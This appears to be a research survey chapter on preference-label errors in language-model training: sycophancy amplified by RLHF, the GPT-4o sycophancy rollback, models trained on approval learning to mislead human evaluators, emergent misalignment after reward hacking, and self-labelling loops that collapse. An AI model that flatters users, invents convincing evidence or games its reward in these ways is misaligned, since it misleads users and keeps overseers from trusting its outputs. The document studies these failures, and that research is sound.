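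The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. But people preferred truthful answers when the other features were equal, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

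A slight preference for agreeable answers can have a large effect after training. If people prefer the agreeable answer 56% of the time, its reward is 0.24 higher than the other answer's. With β = 0.1, the exact solution to the objective behind DPO multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about 11, so a model that endorsed a false belief 10% of the time would do so 55% of the time. This assumes that the labellers give no credit for truth; any credit they did give would counteract the effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions that link preference data to a biased reward and a later change in the model's behaviour.

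Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, so that agreeing with the user meant giving a false answer. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

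Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They weren't the users who held the false beliefs, so when they chose a false answer, it was because they found it convincing rather than flattering. The test was unusually hard because Sharma and colleagues had used a reward model to pick each false answer from 4,096 attempts, and the workers couldn't look anything up.

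Optimising against such a reward model doesn't always make sycophancy worse. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to follow users' wrong suggestions or repeat their mistakes. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback towards what they wanted to hear. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed.

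Agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounts for this in its analysis of three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that the pressure to agree depends on the subject, the user's claim and the labelling instructions. A developer therefore can't correct it by penalising agreement everywhere.

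### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. They used two tasks with known answers: two-option questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset, and programming problems from the APPS dataset.

For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions and the other on human votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded any solution that passed the two easiest tests, because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched each other.

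People then judged answers that the models had given before and after reinforcement learning. They had three minutes for each question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and ten minutes for each program. They were paid more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
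| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 and 23.5 points on the questions and by 18.3 points on the programs, while the models became barely more accurate. Each question has only two options, so judging an answer amounts to choosing between them, and an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. If a developer used those judgements as preference labels, the labels would have a noise rate above 0.5.

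The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs than on those from before training, so they hadn't become careless. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong options more consistently. Their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

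### A replication that failed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the story questions. The program gave the model only about the first 500 tokens of each story, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the examples then lacked the information needed to find the answer. The reward models received none of the story. The researchers point out that the model therefore couldn't learn to be right, and the reward models could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

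They reran the original set-up with the general reward model and, like Wen and colleagues, found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then supplied the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs doesn't fully support this. When they kept the new model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but the change of model or prompt must also have affected the result. They reran only this setting and had no human evaluators, so they didn't directly test the rise in accepted wrong answers.

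*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that many developers truncate text, and that they themselves withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long sources. They still claim that the models became misleading without anyone intending it.

The experiment is still informative about a labeller who can't check the facts, but it is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally try to supply the relevant text. The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answer length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Even so, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

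### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April because it had made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users rate single answers rather than comparing pairs, but their ratings can contain the same systematic error. OpenAI says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. In its early assessment, this reward and other changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the data were, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier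 post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The tests before release had a related weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. If users rate agreeable answers higher, a trial that relies on their approval will tend to make sycophancy look like an improvement.

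### Does the effect stay within the task?

A model that learns to give bad answers in one area may also start to behave badly in others, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues, who named the effect, trained GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, and the model then gave malicious replies to unrelated prompts. The evidence for this effect differs between SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO.

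In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect after SFT on several synthetic datasets, and also in models without safety training. They compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and identified patterns that correspond to undesirable characters, or personas. The pattern for a toxic persona controlled the effect most strongly. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the change.

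Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models, including ones linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single pattern made up to 62% of a previously well-behaved model's answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on human-written documents with objectionable content did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic instructions and answers made from the same content did. The synthetic examples have one answer per instruction, so they aren't preference pairs, but the results suggest that bad content does more harm when the model learns to give it as a reply.

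Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also produced emergent misalignment in reasoning models through reinforcement learning. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers trained a large model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards without doing the task properly. The model then misbehaved far outside those environments. The researchers had chosen the environments because they were easy to exploit, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary labelling mistakes would have this effect.

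The closest results for DPO are side effects of training for other purposes. Pairs from two small Qwen models made Tülu easier to trick into unsafe answers. Neutral data passed on a habit of agreeing with users to the model trained on it. Nemotron-8B kept its mathematics and science scores after training on fully reversed pairs, but those tests don't measure its conduct.

If the persona explanation is right, the kind of wrong answer should matter. An honest person could easily write 410 for 17 × 24, so training a model to prefer that answer is unlikely to make it adopt a hostile character. Deliberately insecure code suggests an author with much worse intentions. Systematic errors may fall between the two, because a labeller who always rewards bluffing or flattery favours the same character on every subject. A direct test would train models on the same questions and wrong answers using SFT,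 reinforcement learning and DPO, then compare their behaviour on unrelated prompts.

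## What happens when a model labels its own answers?

A model can improve by training on its own labels, and in some mathematics experiments it improved about as much as it did when trained on known answers. Longer training can reverse the gains, and in one experiment the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. In most direct comparisons so far, labels from outside the model gave better results.

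### The self-rewarding loop

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, one model both writes the answers and labels them. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, describe the loop:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model scores them.
3. The developer pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and marks the first as preferred.
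4. DPO on these pairs produces a new model, which begins the next round.

In the original version, the model scores answers by following written judging instructions. Wang and colleagues found that this didn't work for models with about seven billion parameters, whose performance fell in the first round. Their version takes the score from the model's own probabilities instead:

score = log π_t(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)

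Here π_t is the current model and π₀ is the model before any training. If training has raised one answer's log-probability from −60 to −52 and another's from −40 to −37, the first scores 8 and the second 3, although the second is still far more likely. The score therefore measures how much training has raised an answer's log-probability, and the next round pushes the model further in the same direction.

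### The same mistake in the answer and the score

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that 7 × 24 is 158. It works out 17 × 24 as 240 + 158 and answers 398. When it later checks its answers, it makes the same mistake, accepts 398 and rejects 408. Checking more carefully wouldn't help, because each check uses the same wrong fact.

This can build up over several rounds. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model picks the right one as a labeller exactly as often as it writes it. If β = 1 and the developer updates the reference model every round, perfect DPO training multiplies the odds that the model writes the right answer by the odds that the label favours it. These odds are equal here, so each round squares them.

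| Labeller | Right at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| The model itself | 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |
| An outside labeller who is right 70% of the time | 40% | 61% | 78% | 89% |

The outside labeller makes many mistakes, but it doesn't make more of them when the model does. In practice, a model's judgements don't follow its answers this closely, although GPT-4o was only slightly better at judging difficult pairs of answers than at answering the questions itself.

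### Rankings that change between rounds

Wang and colleagues ran two rounds of the loop on Llama 3 and Llama 2 models of about this size, after SFT on 3,400 human-written examples. The models wrote five answers to each prompt. Most prompts came from the training questions of five tests covering science, everyday social situations and school arithmetic.

To test whether the labels were stable, the researchers had successive models rank the same five answers to each prompt. They then measured how many of the ten pairs of answers the models put in the same order. The Llama 3 models from before and after the first round agreed on 39% of pairs, and those from before and after the second round agreed on 46%, while two random rankings would agree on 50%. The first two models picked both the same best answer and the same worst answer for 3% of prompts, compared with 5% for random rankings.

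Wang and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the loop forcing a choice between answers of similar quality. That probably explains some of it, but if the models broke ties at random, agreement would move towards 50%, not below it, so part of the ranking must have reversed between rounds.

Their remedy, CREAM, uses the disagreement to decide how far to trust the labels. Let C be the share of pairs that the current model and the previous one rank in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The loss is then

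C × L(w,l) + (1 − C) × L(l,w)

where L(w,l) and L(l,w) are, as in robust DPO, the losses for the pair as labelled and with its answers swapped. This is label smoothing, with the amount of doubt set by measurement. C is the same for every pair in a round, so it indicates how much to doubt the labels in general but not which ones are wrong.

With CREAM, agreement between successive models rose to 73% and then 92%. Agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, since models that always prefer the longer answer would also agree perfectly. Smoothing by itself also makes successive models more alike, because it limits how much a round can change the model. The better evidence is that CREAM ranked pairs with known labels more accurately than the ordinary loop did, although its accuracy didn't exceed 70%.

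### The same loop with outside labels

The researchers also ran the loop with labels from an external reward model, which they corrected using the known answers to training questions from the test tasks. The rest of the method stayed the same. The table gives average accuracy on the five tests.

| Labels | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
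| The model's own | 80.99% | 80.71% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
| The model's own, with CREAM | 81.72% | 83.37% | 48.83% | 50.51% |
| Outside labels | 83.09% | 82.12% | 58.86% | 59.35% |

Before the loop, Llama 3 scored 80.24% and Llama 2 scored 49.35%. Training on outside labels raised Llama 2's accuracy by 10 points, while training on its own labels lowered it by more than 9. CREAM prevented that drop but produced little of the gain that outside labels did.

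With Llama 3, CREAM was more accurate after two rounds than training on outside labels. However, the model trained on outside labels had reached 83.09% after one round, then lost almost five points on arithmetic in the second round. Its first-round accuracy was nearly the same as CREAM's after two. The result is good for a method without an answer key, but it doesn't show that a model's own labels are better than outside ones.

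### Letting the answers vote

A developer can also label answers by majority vote, which needs no scores. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, a vote among nine independent samples raises this to 73%, just as nine independent labels would. If the model is right 40% of the time, the vote lowers this to 27%. With 25 samples, the figures are 85% and 15%. Voting therefore improves accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and reduces it on those it usually gets wrong. If half the questions are of each kind, the votes are right on 50% overall, the same as single answers.

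Voting works better when wrong answers are scattered. A correct answer that the model gives 30% of the time will win a large enough vote if every wrong answer is less common. This is often the case in mathematics, where different mistakes lead to different numbers, but not when most of the wrong attempts contain the same mistake.

Earlier methods of this kind, such as *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* by Prasad and colleagues, usually stopped after one or a few rounds, according to Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, uses reinforcement learning to test what happens when the voting continues. At each step, the model writes 32 answers to each of 16 problems. An answer that matches the most common one for its problem gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. This method has no preference pairs, but its labels come from the model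 in training, so it is the closest evidence on repeated self-labelling.

### How much of the gain remains without an answer key

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compiled results from earlier studies that trained the same model separately on majority votes and on known answers. The last column below is the gain from votes as a share of the gain from known answers.

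| Model | Before training | Known answers | Majority votes | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.9% | 73.1% | 72.8% | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 56.2% | 60.4% | 59.1% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.7% | 59.0% | 58.5% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 43.0% | 47.5% | 46.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 78% | 78.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 52% | 86.5% | 71% | 55% |

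The first two rows average results from two mathematics tests. The other rows use only MATH-500 and are approximate because Wilson and colleagues read the values off a graph. They also list a method called TTRL at about 110%, but warn that this figure is too generous because TTRL trained on the test questions and the model it was compared with did not.

The 100% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weaker evidence than it looks, because in experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards gave the same model 74% of the gain from true rewards on MATH-500. The results for Llama and DeepSeek are harder to explain this way, but known answers raised those models' accuracy by only 4 to 6 points, so small errors in the scores greatly change the percentages.

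### Gains, then one answer to everything

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems that weren't in the training data. At best, training on votes about doubled the model's score. With two of the three training sets, it worked as well as training on known answers.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Here the two models improved equally fast at first. The one trained on votes peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then its accuracy collapsed while its reward rose sharply. The other kept improving. By step 1,200 the model trained on votes answered every problem with incoherent text followed by a final answer of 1.

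Giving the same answer every time earns the highest possible reward. If 12 of 32 answers to a hard problem agree, the average reward is 0.375. If all 32 answers are "1", the average reward is 1. This collapse also tends to last, because once all the answers to a problem receive the same reward, the reward provides no signal for changing the model.

A model gains less from this shortcut on easier problems, because its average reward is already 0.94 when 30 of its 32 answers agree. When the researchers trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO, it didn't collapse in three passes through the data, and its accuracy came close to that of a model trained on the full set with known answers. Selecting the easy problems by how often the model's answers agreed was as effective as selecting them with the answer key.

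Fixing the labels in advance also helped. The researchers had the untrained model vote once on every problem and kept those votes as labels throughout training. Training was stable and reached about the same accuracy as the ordinary method. An answer of 1 now earns a reward only if the untrained model voted for it, so the model can't raise its reward by changing the labels.

### Models that can't learn from their own votes

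*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that majority votes helped far fewer models. Only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models improved reliably, on both mathematics and science. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, but its performance collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. The other models didn't improve.

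The conditions were also easier than they would be without an answer key. Rahman and colleagues used known answers to select problems that each model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. This removed the problems that the model always got wrong, where a vote can only produce a false label.

They suspected that the models that failed were reaching correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them. To test this, before reinforcement learning, they continued Llama-3.2-3B's original training on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and used SFT to teach it full reasoning from 43,500 problems. With both kinds of preparation, the model improved substantially when trained on majority votes. SFT on the final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning, didn't have this effect, even after the extra mathematical text. The standard instruction-tuned version didn't improve from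 votes at all.

A model's votes seem to work best when it can already reason soundly about the subject. This fits the voting calculation, in which labels improve only if the model tends to be right.

### Why wrong votes might cancel out

The calculation treats each question separately, so it can't explain how a model learns to answer questions on which its votes are wrong. Wilson and colleagues argue that this learning comes from the combined effect of all the problems in an update.

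Training adds up the gradients from all these problems and applies the total. A problem's gradient differs from the one the known answer would give only when the vote is wrong, and that difference is an error. Errors that point in unrelated directions largely cancel. A hundred of them, equal in size, add up to about ten times one error, compared with a hundred times if they all point the same way.

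Wilson and colleagues call the part of the total error that is at right angles to the correct update misdirection. Let M be its length divided by the length of the correct update. If the errors and the correct gradients are typically the same size, their result simplifies to

M² = w × [1 + (wB − 1)a] / [1 + (B − 1)g]

- B is the number of problems in the update.
- w is the share of problems on which the vote is wrong.
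- g measures how closely the correct gradients align with each other, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones.
- a measures the same for the errors.

The table shows how far the update turns away from the correct direction when 40% of votes are wrong and g is 0.02, about the value the researchers measured for Qwen3-4B-Base on problems with correct votes.

| Problems per update | Unrelated errors (a = 0) | Errors as aligned as the correct gradients (a = 0.02) |
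|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29° | 30° |
| 256 | 14° | 24° |
| 4,096 | 4° | 22° |

When the errors are unrelated, a large enough batch nearly removes the effect of the wrong votes, even though 40% of the labels are wrong. But the angle never falls much below 22° when the errors are aligned.

### Do the errors really cancel?

To test this, Wilson and colleagues recorded the gradient of every answer from five Qwen and Llama models, so they could calculate the update that any set of labels would have produced. The errors from wrong votes were no more aligned than those from random rewards. They also estimated the cosine of the angle between the average update from votes and the average update from known answers, where 1 means the same direction. The estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, with values above 1 due to chance. The two Llama models have wider uncertainty ranges, which extend down to 0.92 and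 0.94 and would mean angles of 20° or more.

The researchers also reversed some of the correct rewards, either at random or according to length. The length rule counted the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct. These are the cosines for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
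| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Reversing labels at random shrinks the average update but doesn't change its direction. Reversing 30% of labels based on length points the update slightly away from the correct direction, so training would begin to make the model worse. This is strong evidence that a few mistakes of one kind can do more harm than many unrelated ones.

Results from Rahman and colleagues support the argument, but only for some models. They replaced a share of the known answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, the label that a wrong vote would often produce. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels replaced, but Llama models did clearly worse at 50%.

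### Where the argument stops

Even if an update points in the right direction, training as a whole may not lead the model to the right answers. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and tested it on MATH-500. Training on votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, and training on known answers raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of the majority answer out of 64 rose by only 2.6 points with votes and 9.9 with known answers. Training on votes mostly made the model give its usual answer more consistently, while training on known answers more often changed which answer was usual.

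Training on votes did correct some mistakes, though. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest test problems and right on 68. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of the 66 and wrong on only 3 of the 68. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so it must have learned something useful from other problems.

The main comparison of directions also leaves out problems where the answers were all right or all wrong, because known answers produce no gradient there. Votes can still produce one, such as when all the answers are wrong but most agree. For Qwen3-4B-Base, including these problems increased the angle in a single batch from about 22° to 28°. The estimate for the average update hardly changed, which suggests these extra errors cancel too.

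The training was too short to show whether the errors keep cancelling. It lasted 26 steps of 256 problems, or about 6,700 problems. Shafayat and colleagues saw performance peak after 400 to 600 steps of 16 problems, which is 6,400 to 9,600 problems but many more updates. The shorter training already showed small signs of drift. Errors at different steps pointed slightly in the same direction and accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would. The gap between how often answers matched the vote and how often they were correct grew from 9 to 15 points, but barely changed in the model trained on known answers.

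The collapse on DAPO probably happened because the errors became related. Once "1" wins the vote on many different problems, those wrong votes all push the model towards the same answer. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors may also accumulate when a model sees the same problems repeatedly, and recommend fresh, varied ones. That may not be enough, because the decline on DAPO began before the model finished its first pass through the data.

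They also recommend taking votes from the current model. At step 20, votes from the untrained model were almost as accurate as current votes but delivered only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for current votes. This seems to conflict with the stable results that Shafayat and colleagues got from fixed labels. Both could be right, since the model may learn more at each step from current votes, while fixed ones prevent it from making its labels easier to match.

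None of these measurements used preference pairs. DPO also adds up gradients from many examples, so unrelated mistakes should partly cancel too. But a model that scores its own answers may have general preferences, such as for a confident tone, that affect its labels on every subject. Those errors would push training in the same direction from the start, so self-rewarding training is probably less safe than majority voting on mathematics problems.

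## What can be done when not every answer can be checked?

Carefully checking a small share of the answers can help more than having a model judge all of them again. In a test of 13 automatic methods for cleaning preference data, fewer than half of the cleaned datasets produced a better-scoring model than the original data did. A few hundred checked answers can show how often a judge is wrong, but not which of its labels on the unchecked answers are wrong. Marking each answer as good or bad, instead of better or worse than another, could stop training from rewarding the better of two false answers, but only if the marks are correct.

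### Removing suspect pairs or reversing them

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested the 13 methods on four preference datasets. Most of them flag suspect pairs, then either remove the pairs or reverse their labels. One has GPT-4o score both answers and flags the pair if the rejected answer scores higher. Another takes a majority vote of six public reward models. Others rely on simpler signs, such as how much the prompt helps a model predict the answer.

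They trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset, using SFT and then DPO. A reward model outside the group of six scored the trained models' answers. The table shows the average scores for two of the methods.

| Treatment of suspect pairs | Anthropic's human preferences | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Flagged by GPT-4o, removed | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
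| Flagged by GPT-4o, reversed | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Flagged by six reward models, removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flagged by six reward models, reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing suspect pairs usually worked better than reversing them. Yeh and Li tried both treatments with five ways of flagging pairs on each of the four datasets, and removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons. But only 22 of the 52 cleaned versions beat the uncleaned data. Removal by majority vote was the only method that beat it on all four datasets.

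Reversing a flagged label replaces the original labeller's judgement with that of the method that flagged it. If a developer reverses every label that most of the six reward models disagree with, the result is almost the same as having the models label the whole dataset. Removing those pairs instead leaves only the ones on which the original labeller and the reward models agree.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 pairs have reversed labels, and a method flags 200 pairs, of which 120 really are reversed. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 800 pairs, of which 80 (10%) have reversed labels. Reversing the flagged labels instead corrects 120 but makes 80 correct ones wrong, so 160 of the 1,000 labels (16%) are wrong. Reversal gives a lower noise rate than removal only if the share of flagged pairs that were labelled correctly (here 40%) is smaller than the share of unflagged pairs that are labelled wrongly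 (here 10%).

Some pairs have no good label. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the reward models flagged and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. When both answers suggested something harmful, GPT-4o still had to choose one, so it kept about half of these pairs. The six reward models tended to split their votes on them and were more likely to remove them.

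Having GPT-4o score about 160,000 pairs cost only about $350, and running the six reward models took less than six hours on four high-end graphics processors.

The benchmark measures which answers a reward model prefers, not which are true, so it doesn't show that cleaning made the models more accurate. The scoring model may also share preferences with the six used for cleaning. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the 20 leading open reward models used the same base model or very similar training data. Two other reward models ranked the cleaning methods in broadly similar ways, which makes the result more reliable but doesn't rule out a preference shared by all the reward models.

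Cleaning and corrected losses can work together. On all four datasets, removal by majority vote also raised the scores of models trained with robust DPO.

### People with tools, and models with examples

Liu and colleagues collected 40 million public preference pairs and used both people and models to decide which to keep. The first stage ran for eight rounds, each with four steps:

1. People label some pairs. They can search the web, run code and consult language models, but they make the final decision.
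2. The researchers train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and test it on the pairs labelled by people.
3. They look for new pairs similar to the ones that the reward model got wrong.
4. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second stage involved no people. The researchers filtered the remaining pairs with the best reward model from the first stage, a second reward model trained only on human-verified pairs, and language models as judges. They kept 26 million pairs in all.

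In a test of a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Adding similar human-labelled examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points over filtering by language models alone.

People helped much more when they checked the answers. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Those who also had guidelines for each pair improved it by 1.1 points, and those who had both guidelines and tools such as search engines improved it by 3.2. Slight differences in quality between the three groups of pairs could change the score by up to 0.6 points, which could account for the 0.4-point gain but not the 3.2-point gain.

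Over about nine months, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. That suggests around 100,000 labels and a total cost of $10,000 to $70,000. Training on 290,000 carefully filtered pairs was enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, whereas adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the starting data brought no gain.

The finding that language models added almost nothing may be out of date. Liu and colleagues say they couldn't afford to use the newest reasoning models at scale, and the best judges of 2026 are much more accurate on pairs with a known answer.

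When the researchers added discarded pairs with their labels reversed, their largest reward model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This fits the calculation above. They report 92% agreement on the reversed pairs and 86% on the kept ones, so the reversed pairs seem to have had fewer wrong labels. However, they say they didn't rigorously verify the reversed pairs.

### What each way of judging removes

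A developer can also try to get better labels in the first place. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested several procedures on small Qwen3 models, showing each model every pair in both orders. These are the results for the four-billion-parameter model. The mean covers four kinds of task, including the two shown.

| Procedure | Difficult chat | Reasoning | Mean of four kinds | Computation |
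|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judgement | 60.1% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Several judgements combined | 61.7% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Reference answer in the prompt | 70.3% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 78.8% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Asking the same model repeatedly tripled the computation and gained less than one point. Repetition removes the variation between attempts, but it doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

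A reference answer helps a judge that can't solve the problem itself. The references came from another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some may have been wrong. A wrong reference can mislead every judge that sees it. References didn't help the smallest model, whose accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 64.0% to 57.1%.

To remove labels that depend on the order of the answers, a developer can have the judge compare each pair in both orders and keep only the pairs where it picks the same answer twice. Suppose a judge picks the right answer in either order on 50% of pairs, the wrong answer in either order on 10%, and whichever answer comes first on the other 40%. Judging each pair once, in a random order, gives 70% correct labels. Using both orders raises this to 83%, but it takes twice as many judgements and discards 40% of the pairs. The remaining wrong labels are on the pairs where the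 judge prefers the wrong answer in either order.

Keeping only pairs with a large score difference removes close calls, where random error is most likely to reverse the ranking. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of one point, the judge ranks two answers wrongly 24% of the time when their true scores are one point apart, and 2% of the time when they are three points apart. But if the judge also adds three points for a confident tone, tone will cause many of the largest differences, and the filter will favour pairs with this systematic error.

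Several different judges can correct each other's mistakes, but a developer can't detect a mistake they all make from their agreement. Two judges with identical errors agree on every pair, so high agreement can mean that the second judge adds nothing. Different language models often share errors, so a developer needs evidence from outside the judges to find out whether they are right when they agree.

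### Measuring the judge with 200 checked answers

A small set of checked answers can provide this evidence. Suppose a judge accepts 90 of 100 right answers and 20 of 100 wrong ones. Its false rejection rate is then 10% and its false acceptance rate is 20%.

The judge now accepts 62% of a large new set. If θ is the true share of right answers in that set, the judge should accept 90% of that share and 20% of the rest:

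0.62 = 0.90θ + 0.20(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60

By this estimate, 60% of the new answers are right. The method is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from epidemiology. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models used as judges.

The correction is small here but can be much larger. If only 20% of the answers were right, the judge would accept 34%, and if 90% were right, it would accept 83%. A model that improved from 20% to 60% correct would appear to have gained 28 points instead of 40.

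*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the checked sample and the new set. With 1,000 new answers, the formula gives a range of about 52% to 68% in this example. Even an unlimited number of new answers would narrow the range only to about 53% to 67%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 checked answers.

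Checking 200 of the new answers directly would give nearly the same precision, about seven points either way. The method becomes worthwhile when the judge is more accurate or when the developer can reuse the checked sample for many new sets. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time to beat direct checking. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

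The correction is unstable when very few answers have been checked. Suppose the developer had checked only ten right and ten wrong answers. If the model judge accepted 9 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones, the estimate would still be 60%. If it accepted 8 and 1, the estimate would be 74%, and if it accepted 9 and 4, the estimate would be 44%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* by estimating the judge's error rates and the share of wrong answers together, while keeping the error rates within a plausible range taken from the checked sample. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Making the estimates separately for answers on which the judge was more confident and less confident lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when few answers had been checked.

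### When the judge's error rates change

The correction still works when the new set has a different share of right answers, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Training can change those rates, because a model trained on a judge's approval may learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts.

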